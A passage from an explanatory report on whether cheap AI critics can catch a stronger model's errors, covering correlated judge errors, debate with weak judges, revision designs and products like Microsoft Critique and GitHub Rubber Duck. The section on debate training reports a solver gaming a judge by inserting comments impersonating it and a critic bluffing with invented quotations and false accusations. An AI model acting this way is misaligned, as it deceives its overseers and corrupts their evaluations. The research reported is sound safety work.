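The cheap critic missed four out of five errors, although its comments were at least as likely to be right as GPT-5.4's. It found 35% of the factual errors but only 7% of the places where the work lacked a way to recover if something went wrong. Opus 4.6 reviewed the pieces without seeing the original request. When Flash also reviewed them without the request, it found 24% of the errors, and Song found no clear difference in overall performance between the two models.

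On the tutorials, every outside reviewer, including Flash, scored higher than Opus 4.6 did on its own work. This would support using a cheaper model to critique written answers, but the comparison may be unfair to Opus 4.6 because a program matched the reviewers' comments with Korean descriptions of the errors, and many of Opus 4.6's reviews were in English.

The program could also count a comment as a match if it was on the right line but missed the error, and it counted comments about real faults that nobody had planted as false alarms. Song did not check the matches by hand, so the percentages are rough. Opus 4.6 planted the errors deliberately, and they may be easier or harder to find than its accidental ones.

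Song sorted the outside reviewers' unmatched comments by keyword and attributed 187 of 1,995 to gaps or biases in the reviewer's own knowledge. In 136 of these false alarms, the reviewer claimed that some feature or tool did not exist. This matters to users of cheap critics because cheap models are often older, and an older model may object to anything that appeared after its training. A quick web search will usually show whether the feature or tool exists.

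### Why repeating the check stops helping

Nie and colleagues found that a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so running a weak critic several times may not catch many more errors than running it once.

Suppose a critic checks 100 wrong answers and passes 30 of them as correct. If its mistakes were random, a second check would pass 30% of those 30, leaving 9, and after five checks there would probably be none. Suppose instead that 20 of the answers contain a kind of error the critic never detects, and that it passes each of the other 80 one time in eight. The first check would again pass about 30 answers, but further checks would soon stop helping because those 20 would pass every time.

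| Number of checks | Wrong answers left if mistakes are random | Wrong answers left if 20 are in a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 21 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the errors that remain after the first check are ones this critic misses every time. One check can't reveal this problem, because both critics pass 30 answers.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case. If a user keeps only answers that pass *k* checks, the share of them that are correct is

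*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*)

where *p* is the share of all answers that are correct and *m* is the average chance that a wrong answer passes all *k* checks. The formula assumes that the critic never rejects a correct answer. In Han's example, half the answers are correct, and a wrong answer has a 30% chance on average of passing one check. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five of them would be correct. With a modest correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same wrong answer, the true figure is 95.3%. Anyone who assumed independence would expect about one error in 400 and get nearly one in 20.

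If the critic also rejects some correct answers, additional checks can make the surviving answers less reliable. This happens when the critic consistently misses certain errors but is only moderately likely to accept most correct answers. Each new check then removes more correct answers than wrong ones. Han's results come from mathematics and simulated data, so they show how repeated checking can fail but not how often it does.

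Pandit and colleagues saw something similar with a real critic, gpt-oss-20B. A majority vote over as many as 16 of its quick judgements was hardly better than a single one. Letting the model reason for longer before judging raised its score for marking individual steps from 60 to 71 out of 100. For a user who can spend a little more, a higher effort setting is probably better value than repeated checks.

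#### Different critics with the same blind spots

The earlier estimate that nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

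The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Here *r* was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / 4.1, or about 2.2. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent judges would hardly ever have all made the same mistake. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single model on 71.8%. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these errors may be defensible readings that the models share. But the estimate was almost the same, 2.0 votes, when Kohli had the models choose the better of two responses.

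### Critics from another family

If related models tend to miss the same errors, a critic from a different model family should catch more of them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They compared the accuracy of the answers each critic approved with the accuracy of all the answering model's answers. The gain was largest with critics from another family, smaller with critics from the same family, and smallest when models checked their own answers.

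Lu and colleagues also found that critics approved more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the answering model. Another reason the strongest models gained little from checking their own work is that they had often already checked it while solving the problem. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did this in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with only 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

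*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar bias when six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models'. The analysis allowed for differences in how readily the models accept answers in general and how easy their errors are to miss.

Among today's leading models, choosing one from a different developer may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models which of two responses was better. On a general test, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.42 for leading models from different developers and 0.40 for the Gemini models. Question difficulty, measured by how well small open models did, didn't explain the overlap.

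The correlation between a leading model and a small open model was only 0.07, but that alone doesn't make the small model a good critic. The small models were right only 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the leading ones, so many of their disagreements with a leading model must have been mistakes. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 scored 93.3% without help.

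On a second test, about the safety of responses, the two groups were nearly equal, at 65% and 68%, and the mixed panel scored 71.3%, compared with 67.3% for the leading models alone. A cheap critic that makes different errors from the answering model therefore seems most useful on tasks where the two are about equally good. However, the models voted without giving reasons. A user who can check a written objection might benefit from a critic that is often wrong but occasionally catches an error the strong model misses.

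Song's results also suggest that different reviewers find different errors. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two by Opus 4.6 found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so much of the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer. None of the pairs included the cheap reviewer.

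### Making up for a weak critic

#### Combining several

The people most optimistic about weak critics want to combine them more cleverly than by counting votes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B writes many answers to each question, a collection of models with up to 72 billion parameters scores them, and Weaver selects the answer with the best combined score. Because the scoring models vary greatly in quality, Weaver gives more weight to the better ones.

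Weaver estimates how accurate each critic is, mostly by comparing how often each pair of critics agrees. Two critics that make independent mistakes will agree often only if both are usually right. To estimate how many answers are right overall, Weaver needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions.

When Weaver chose its answers, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 87.7% on a set of reasoning and mathematics tests, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini, a much stronger model. The researchers then trained a tiny model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation needed for checking by up to 99.97%.

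This is the best evidence that weak critics can be combined into a strong one, but it doesn't solve the user's problem. Weaver picks the best of many answers and can succeed whenever at least one of them is right. A user with a single answer needs to know whether that answer is wrong, and a score comes with no explanation they can check. The answering model was larger than most of the critics, but it wasn't a leading model, whose errors would be especially hard to spot. Weaver's method of estimating the critics' accuracy also assumes that they err independently of each other, both on right answers and on wrong ones. Results from Kohli and from Hossain and colleagues suggest that this is often false. When several critics share a blind spot, their agreement will make them all look more accurate than they are.

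#### Training the answering model to be checkable

Developers can also train the answering model to write solutions that are easier to check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a version of a prover-verifier game, in which a powerful "prover" has to convince a smaller, weaker "verifier". A helpful prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, while a "sneaky" one learned to write wrong but convincing solutions, which gave the verifier practice against errors designed to fool it. The aim was *legibility*, meaning reasoning that a small model or a person can follow and judge accurately.

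If this worked for leading models, they would lay out their reasoning in a way that exposed their errors, which would address the main problem in the 15-model experiment. Recchia and colleagues point out that legibility might decline as problems get harder, and that a prover might then produce misleading arguments. Only the developer can train the model this way. A user can ask for an answer in short, justified steps, but asking has much less effect than training.

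#### Giving the critic tools

A weak critic that can use a search engine or run code doesn't have to rely only on what it learned in training. This matters most for factual questions. Lu and colleagues found that checking improved accuracy most in mathematics and logic puzzles, and less on questions that required factual or specialist knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. If a cheap model hasn't learned when Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, it can't correct a wrong date from memory, but it can look up the right one.

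*VeriHarness* (2026) explains how tools can help a critic even when it is the same model as the one answering and has the same tools. The answering model has a whole task to complete, while the critic can spend a search or a calculation on one doubtful claim. The critic can also compare several attempts at the same task and check the particular values on which they disagree. A user could do this cheaply by asking the strong model the same question twice and having the critic investigate only the differences, but this will miss any error that appears in both answers.

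The same advantages should apply to a weaker critic. OpenAI's code reviewer also did better with tools, but it too was as strong as the answering model. A weak critic still has to choose which claims to check and interpret the results. It would probably do best on dates, quotations, calculations and code that either runs or doesn't. Tools would help it less with a strong model's most troublesome errors, such as the missing solution *x* = 0. Substituting *x* = 3 into the equation confirms that 3 is a solution but doesn't reveal that another is missing.

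## How good the critic must be compared with its reader

A weak critic misses many of a strong model's errors, but the reader may miss even more. A cheap model that is less reliable on Egyptian history than the answering model is probably still more reliable than someone reading about the Suez Canal for the first time. So the critic's usefulness may depend more on how it compares with the reader than with the answering model.

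### Strong critics and weaker judges

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this in May. One model answered each problem and then, with different instructions, acted as the critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker model from the same developer was the judge. The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. All have a definite right answer, so the researchers could check every verdict.

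In the baseline, the answering model always argued for the answer it had chosen, with no critic to reply. In some earlier experiments, the model had to defend an answer that it hadn't chosen and that was often wrong, which made unopposed defence look worse than it would be in practice. In another version of the baseline, the judge saw only the answer.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting wrong answers and one for spotting correct ones. This stops a judge from doing well just by approving everything. In the first section's example, 80 of 100 answers were correct. A judge that approved all 100 would be right 80% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 44 out of 100, because its F1 for spotting wrong answers would be zero. The invented critic, which was right 87% of the time, would score 81.

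The table shows how many points the critic added to each judge's macro-F1. The last column compares a single critique with the answer alone, which is the choice most users face.

| Answering model and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over unopposed defence | Gain from one critique over the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 17.7 |
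| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 2.3 |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairings. It made no clear difference in the last two, though the experiment could have missed gains of 3 to 5 points. Part of the gain in the first pairing came from the judge's instructions, which told it to distrust the answering model's defence and construct its own tests. Without those instructions, the judge did better on its own, and the critic's advantage over unopposed defence fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure. The gpt-oss judge mostly did worse without the instructions.

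Compared with unopposed defence, the critic helped mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers. These approvals fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all answers in the larger Qwen pairing, and from 18.3% to 8.3% in the Gemini pairing. The judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. When Opus 4.5 saw the answer alone, however, it rejected about a third of the correct answers. The critic's agreement led it to accept nearly all of them, along with a few more wrong ones.

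A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. The full version also had the answering model and the critic reply to each other, but in the three successful pairings the judges reached the same verdict without these replies 94–99% of the time. With the Opus models, critique and judgement cost about $0.76 a puzzle without replies and $1.55 with them. When two copies of the answering model each wrote and defended an answer instead of facing a critic, the judge did no better in one Qwen pairing and worse in the other.

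### Whether the score flattered the critic

Another debate researcher objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges that approve and reject in similar numbers, even if they are guessing. The larger Qwen judge approved 79% of answers with the critic and 86% with unopposed defence. About 74% of the answers were correct, so a judge guessing at random would score 49.8 at the first approval rate and 48.7 at the second. This effect therefore explains only about one point of the 14-point difference.

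The researchers also recalculated the results using balanced accuracy, as Pandit and colleagues did. This measure averages accuracy on correct answers and accuracy on wrong answers. The three gains were still 13 to 14 points, compared with 8 to 11 points in ordinary accuracy, which is easier to interpret. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot and colleagues (2026) recommend balanced accuracy for choosing between AI judges. It ranks judges in the same order as Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate.

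### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions to explain why some pairings succeeded and others failed. The critic must be better than the judge alone at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

Models that solved 60–74% of the problems scored 76–91% when they judged answers. This advantage appeared in all five pairings, including the two that failed, so it isn't enough to make a critic helpful. The judge also finds judging easier than answering. The next table, calculated from the published error counts, compares the critics with the judges working alone. It leaves out the Gemini pairing, where the answers sometimes differed between versions.

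| Critic / judge | Critic's detection rate | Critic's false alarm rate | Judge's detection rate alone | Judge's false alarm rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73% | 5% | 36% | 6% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 49% | 3% | 60% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 47% | 4% | 60% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 63% | 16% | 68% | 21% |

Qwen3.5-122B caught twice as many wrong answers as its judge. Opus 4.6 caught fewer than its judge but hardly ever rejected a correct answer. The critics in the last two rows had neither advantage over their judges, and gpt-oss-120B caught fewer wrong answers than a judge about a sixth of its size.

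To test the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus read the judges' reasoning and record whether each judge had done its own checking, such as tracing a program on a particular input. In the successful pairings, judges had done their own checking for 78–100% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so for 67% when it saw only the answer and 16% when it also saw a critique. For the small Qwen judge, the share fell from 61% to 25%. No person reviewed Claude's labels, so the percentages are rough, but the drops are too large to dismiss. Seeing a critique seems to have made these two judges do less of their own checking.

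In one successful case, a program had to build a tree of *n* nodes whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The program accepted any total from *n* upwards, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge ran the examples supplied with the problem, checked off a list of properties and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out again, tried a three-node tree, where the minimum is 5, and found that the program would return a tree with the wrong total.

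In a case from the gpt-oss pairing, a program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer is 1. The critic named that input, though it misstated what the program would print. The judge claimed that the program had a special rule for 0, which it did not, and approved the program with 99% confidence. Elasky and colleagues present this as a judge treating a critique as testimony, but the judge rejected a correct objection because of a rule it had made up.

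The evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first. In the successful pairings, judges who saw a critique scored within 3 points of the critic, about what they would have scored by copying its verdicts. The researchers later analyzed the code tasks and found that judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. They suspect that much of what looked like checking was judges accepting the critic's verdict. The questions that critics get wrong are probably harder for judges too, which could explain some of the drop.

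### Stronger readers gain less

The best evidence that the reader matters comes from a rerun in which only the judge changed. The researchers gave the larger Qwen pairing's code answers and critiques to Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written the answers. Without critiques, it had a macro-F1 of 80.1, compared with 66.1 for the original judge. With them, both judges scored about 85. The same critiques raised the weaker judge's macro-F1 by 18.5 points and the stronger judge's by 4.6. The answering model and the critic had not changed, so the gap between them can't explain the difference.

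The answering model's strength still matters indirectly. In the 15-model experiment, the same critic caught a smaller share of a stronger model's errors, and a critic that finds few errors is little help to any reader.

Doctors show a similar pattern with AI advice. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), AI support raised the share of correct stroke-treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialists and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists. Expert specialists did not improve significantly, but they had less room to improve. The AI in this study recommended treatments instead of criticising an answer.

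Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues call theirs a hypothesis. The judges were all models, and each critic was the same model that wrote the answer. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the reader gets weaker, but it didn't include a critic cheaper than the answering model.

The researchers later added three pairings on mathematics. In two of them, the judge did better with the critic than with only the answering model's defence. In the gpt-oss pairing, which was one of the two, the judge scored 75.0 when it saw only the answer, 68.2 after the defence, and 74.6 after a full exchange with the critic, so the critic only made up for the damage done by the defence. Defence also led the Opus judge to approve more wrong puzzle answers, up from 16.0% to 27.7% of all answers. A user who asks the strong model to justify an answer they doubt may therefore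 become more confident in its errors.

### Learning from a critic worse than oneself

If the critic is better than its reader at finding errors, the reader can benefit by copying its verdicts, but a worse critic can help only if the reader checks its critiques.

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's recommendation. Its main example is a maze that may or may not have a way out. If the AI merely says that there is one, people have to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it draws a route, they can check whether the route crosses a wall. A correct route proves that there is a way out, and a bad one takes little time to reject, so even an AI that is wrong more often than the person can help. But a bad route doesn't prove that the maze has no exit, just as refuting a critic's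 objection doesn't prove that the answer is right.

Fok and Weld also classified 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed this kind of checking. In the five that did, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanations brought no clear benefit of this kind. They knew the results when they classified the tasks, which may have made the pattern look stronger. One of the five was Bowman and colleagues' chatbot experiment, where people may have gained by answering questions they already knew the answers to. Recchia and colleagues expect that advantage to shrink as models improve.

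Other evidence supports the idea that people can learn from a weaker assistant. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, but did better than either alone when the people were better. The fact-checking raters at Google DeepMind also benefited from search results from an assistant that was less accurate than they were. So the first condition seems to apply more to a critic's verdicts than to evidence that readers can check.

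An objection can be harder to check than it looks. In one of Elasky and colleagues' examples, the critic traced a correct program line by line, forgot one update and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the answering model pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. A reader would have had to run the program or trace it very carefully to find the mistake. Critics wrongly rejected 3–11% of all the code answers they saw but only 1–2% of all the puzzle answers, perhaps because it is easier to make a false trace of a program seem plausible.

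### Weak judges and bluffing critics

Weaker readers can gain more from a critic but are also easier to fool. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained one model to act as both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions. The solver earned a reward when the judge approved its solution, and the critic earned one when the judge rejected it.

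Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. The judge approved more solutions, but fewer were correct. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could barely solve the problems itself. A critique made this judge more reliable, and letting the solver reply helped further, though the reply had made no difference with the normal judge. This suggests Elasky and colleagues' finding about replies may not apply to readers who can't check an objection themselves.

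But the critic facing the weakened judge learned to bluff. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and used bold type and capital letters. These bluffs easily swayed the judge. When the solver could reply, the judge focused more on the mathematics, although the solver also used capitals and accusations.

The critic could also win by writing more. In early tests without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. Telling the critic to be honest did not help, because the reward for winning outweighed the instruction. In a separate test, the critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones but made slow progress at convincing the judge of the truth, so finding errors and persuading a weak reader are evidently different skills. A user's cheap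 critic has probably not had this kind of training, so its bluffing should be less extreme.

### What this implies for novices and experts

The two conditions only suggest how a cheap critic would affect novices and experts. A novice will often meet the first condition by knowing less than the critic, but be unable to check its objections. An expert can check them but may know more than the critic.

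The earlier hypothetical critic catches 40% of a strong model's 50 errors in 1,000 answers and flags 10% of the correct answers. Suppose a novice working alone catches 10% of the errors and rejects 2% of the correct answers. The novice would make 125 mistakes by copying the critic, compared with 64 working alone, even though the critic has higher balanced accuracy (65% against 54%). Approving every answer unread would produce 50 mistakes.

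Balanced accuracy doesn't show this because it gives the 50 wrong answers as much weight as the 950 correct ones. The problem was smaller in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where between a quarter and two-fifths of the answers were wrong. By copying the critic, the novice would catch 15 more errors than they do alone but also reject 76 more correct answers. Copying would therefore be worthwhile only if missing an error were more than about five times as bad as rejecting a correct answer. For most purposes, this novice should act only on objections they can confirm, such as one about a wrong date.

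Now suppose an expert catches 60% of the errors alone and rejects 1% of the correct answers. This expert would do worse by copying the critic, but could still benefit from checking its flags. If the two miss errors independently, about 8 of the critic's 20 true flags will point to errors the expert missed. An expert who checked all 115 flags could correct those 8 errors and dismiss the 95 false alarms. The gain would be smaller if the critic mainly caught obvious errors, which the expert would have noticed anyway.

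Real experts don't always check so carefully. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more likely to follow wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, the AI was right 80% of the time. With the most helpful display, tutors' accuracy rose from 69.6% to 72.9% and non-tutors' from 71.4% to 76.8%. The tutors were no more accurate without the AI, so their experience seems to have made them more resistant to its advice but no better at judging it. Both groups gained much less than they would have by copying the AI's answers, whereas the model judges in the successful pairings roughly matched their critics.

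Experts can also trust an AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which probably built trust. The suggestions were ratings, which a radiologist can adopt without considering any argument.

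Elasky and colleagues advise testing whether the critic beats the judge on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong. A user could do this in a subject they know well, but the result might not hold in the unfamiliar subjects where they most need help. They would also need a fairly large set, because 30 answers from a model that is wrong once in 20 would contain only one or two errors.

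## Whether users should see the critique or only a revised answer

Users who can't check a critic's objections might do better without seeing them. The answering model could instead read the critique and revise its answer, or the critique could be used only to flag answers that need a closer check.

### Showing, revising and triage

In the Suez Canal example, users who see the critique read the correct objection to the date 1952, or the mistaken one about locks, and decide for themselves whether to change anything.

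A revision system sends the critique back to the stronger model and shows the user only the revised answer. The stronger model may well identify 1956 as the right year once the critique supplies it, and it probably has enough information about the canal to reject the objection about locks. But if it accepts that objection, the user reads about locks that don't exist and never learns that the first draft was right about them.

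Triage uses the critique only to flag answers for checking. A stronger model or a person checks the flagged answers, and the rest go straight to the user. The critic doesn't have to explain the fault, so triage can use a model that detects faults it can't describe, like the summarising models that Saunders and colleagues tested.

The earlier hypothetical critic flags 20 of a strong model's 50 errors in 1,000 answers, along with 95 correct answers. Suppose again that users catch 30% of errors alone. With the critiques, they catch 80% of the flagged errors and 20% of the others, but abandon 5% of the flagged correct answers. Suppose also that the answering model, when it revises, corrects 12 of the flagged errors and makes 5 correct answers wrong, and that the stronger checker used in triage corrects 16 and makes 2 wrong.

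| Design | Mistakes left per 1,000 answers | False alarms the user reads |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 35 | 0 |
| Critique shown | 33 | 95 |
| Revision, user as careful as before | 30 | 0 |
| Revision, user catches only 20% of errors | 34 | 0 |
| Triage, user as careful as before | 25 | 0 |
| Triage, user catches only 20% of errors | 29 | 0 |

With these numbers, revision does better than showing the critique if the user keeps reading as carefully as before. If they relax because another model has already checked the answer, almost all the benefit disappears. The benefit of showing the critique depends more on how the user handles false alarms, as in the earlier net-gain calculation. Triage does best mainly because the example assumes a good checker, and it requires 115 extra checks. Neither revision nor triage addresses the 30 errors the critic missed.

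### Microsoft's Critique and Council

Microsoft offers both a revised report and a way to see where two models disagree. Its Researcher agent, part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, searches the web and a company's own files and writes long reports. Since March 2026 it has had a feature called Critique. According to Microsoft, OpenAI's GPT drafts the report, then Anthropic's Claude revises it to improve its structure, completeness and citations. The user receives the revised report.

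The other feature, Council, now called Model Council, gives the same question to GPT and Claude separately. The user gets both full reports and a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each adds. Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026) calls the summary a "cover letter". Users can check the points where the reports disagree, even though Council doesn't ask either model to critique the other. But they have to read two long reports or trust the summary. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, two opposing reports brought no clear benefit, although a single model argued both sides. Agreement between the reports is also weaker evidence that they are right if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

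Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports a gain of 7.0 points and a score 13.88% above that of Perplexity Deep Research, the best system in the benchmark's original paper. The comparison with Perplexity doesn't show how much the review contributed, since the two systems differ in many other ways.

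Both features are still early releases. An archived roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026), last updated in August, lists Critique as in development, with general release planned for December 2026. According to Microsoft's help pages, both features are available only to customers in Frontier, its programme for trying experimental features. The pages differ on how Critique starts. One tells users to select it from a menu, while *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes it as running automatically in the default mode once an administrator has enabled Anthropic's models. Some users may therefore not know whether a second model has reviewed their report.

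### GitHub's Rubber Duck

GitHub launched Rubber Duck in April 2026 as a critic inside Copilot CLI, a coding agent that developers run from the command line. The main model passes its plan, code or tests to a model from another family, which lists the problems it finds and suggests fixes. The main model then decides what to change.

GitHub tested Rubber Duck on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks from open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the code and GPT-5.4 criticised it. Together they closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. The pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on problems that involved at least three files and would normally take at least 70 steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems. GitHub's announcement doesn't give the models' overall scores, so the gap between Sonnet and Opus may not have been large.

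In one of GitHub's examples, a loop overwrote the same entry on each pass, so search queries lost three of their four filter categories without any error message. A user who received the finished program could easily have missed the bug.

This is good evidence for using a second model but not for using a cheap critic, because the cheaper model wrote the code and a peer or stronger model criticised it. Similarly, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) found that Code Llama and GPT-3.5 repaired their programs more successfully with feedback from a stronger model than with their own. In May, GitHub upgraded the critic for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5 and added a Claude critic for GPT sessions. Rubber Duck became generally available in June.

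The figures for Critique and Rubber Duck come from the companies that sell them. These figures measure the quality of the output, not whether users find more of the errors that remain. A revision that removes the obvious mistakes could make users less suspicious of the subtle ones.

### Weaker critics of stronger models

A cheaper model's critique can improve a stronger model's answer only if it gives the stronger model useful new information. This may be difficult, since critiques in Elasky and colleagues' study helped the stronger Qwen judge much less than the weaker one.

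Experiments with weaker critics have had mixed results. In *Generate-Feedback-Refine*, Pan, Phang and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the model that wrote a program, the one that gave feedback and the one that revised the program. Feedback from weaker models was sometimes as effective as feedback from stronger ones. Feedback followed by revision consistently helped on two of the three sets of programming problems. On the third, MBPP, it helped mainly when the model that wrote the program was weak, which is less relevant to someone with a strong answering model.

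*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly the revision design. A strong model answered, a much smaller model from the same family criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The table shows how often a single answer was right.

| Test | Critic | Answering model | No critique | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion parameters | Phi-4, 14 billion | 50.5% | 52.0% |
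| IFEval (following instructions) | Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | Phi-4, 14 billion | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The gain on AIME is two more problems out of 60, and the gain on GPQA Diamond is about three questions out of 198, so either could be due to chance. The gain on IFEval is much larger. IFEval uses instructions such as a word limit or a required format, and a small model can often detect that an answer has broken one even if it would have written a worse answer itself.

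The experiment has no comparison in which the strong model reread and revised its answer without a critique, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt.

Another part of the experiment suggests that revision helped even when the critique was poor. Where possible, the researchers picked a critique that had led the strong model to change a right answer to a wrong one, then reused it with several first answers to the same question. They measured how often at least one of four revised answers was right. On IFEval, the figure was 81.6% with critiques chosen this way, 84.6% with ordinary ones and 72.3% with no critique or revision. Many questions may have had no critique that spoiled an answer, so this isn't a pure test of bad advice.

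The bad critiques made results worse on GPQA Diamond, where at least one of four answers was right 68.2% of the time with them, compared with 74.7% with no critiques and 77.3% with ordinary ones. Evidently, a strong model can't always filter out a bad objection to an answer on a difficult science question.

Revision also runs the strong model twice for each answer. The eight runs needed for four revised answers to each GPQA Diamond question could instead have produced eight first answers, and at least one would have been right 81.3% of the time. This shows how much of an apparent benefit can come from running the strong model more often, but it doesn't make the extra answers more useful than critiques, because a user couldn't tell which of the eight was right.

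Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to answer as it would after reading a good critique. In the best case, this training raised the model's IFEval score from 61.6% to 68.7% without a critic. They selected the good critiques by checking whether each revised answer was correct, which a user who doesn't know the answer can't do.

### When the critique contains mistakes

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on bad critiques, which concerned training rather than the revision of a single answer. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, trained experts criticised a model's descriptions of videos. The model revised each description, and the experts corrected their critique until the description was accurate. The researchers then used the descriptions and critiques to train a smaller open model.

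To find out which qualities of a critique mattered, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the experts' critiques in three ways. The first was to introduce an error, either by replacing a correct point with a wrong one or by objecting to a description that was already right. For example, "the man is wearing black, not white" became "the man is wearing blue, not white". The second was to leave out a necessary correction. The third was to remove the suggested fix, which turned the same critique into "the man is not wearing white". They also tried critiques that Gemini wrote itself after watching the video.

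| Critiques used in training | Description score | Chose the better of two descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts', after a quality check | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Suggested fix removed | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| Necessary correction left out | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| False point added | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% |

The description score measures how closely the wording matches a reference description. A model trained on the finished descriptions alone scored 12.0, so critiques with false points added almost nothing to the score. With those critiques, the model was also slightly worse than chance at choosing the better description.

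These results suggest that a vague critique is less harmful than a wrong one, though they don't show how often a false objection spoils a correct answer when a model revises it. A critic that isn't sure of the date could ask the answering model to check when Egypt nationalised the canal, without proposing a year. Jin and colleagues similarly argue that a weak critic can help by pointing in a useful direction, even if it can't supply the correction.

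### Attention and hidden disagreement

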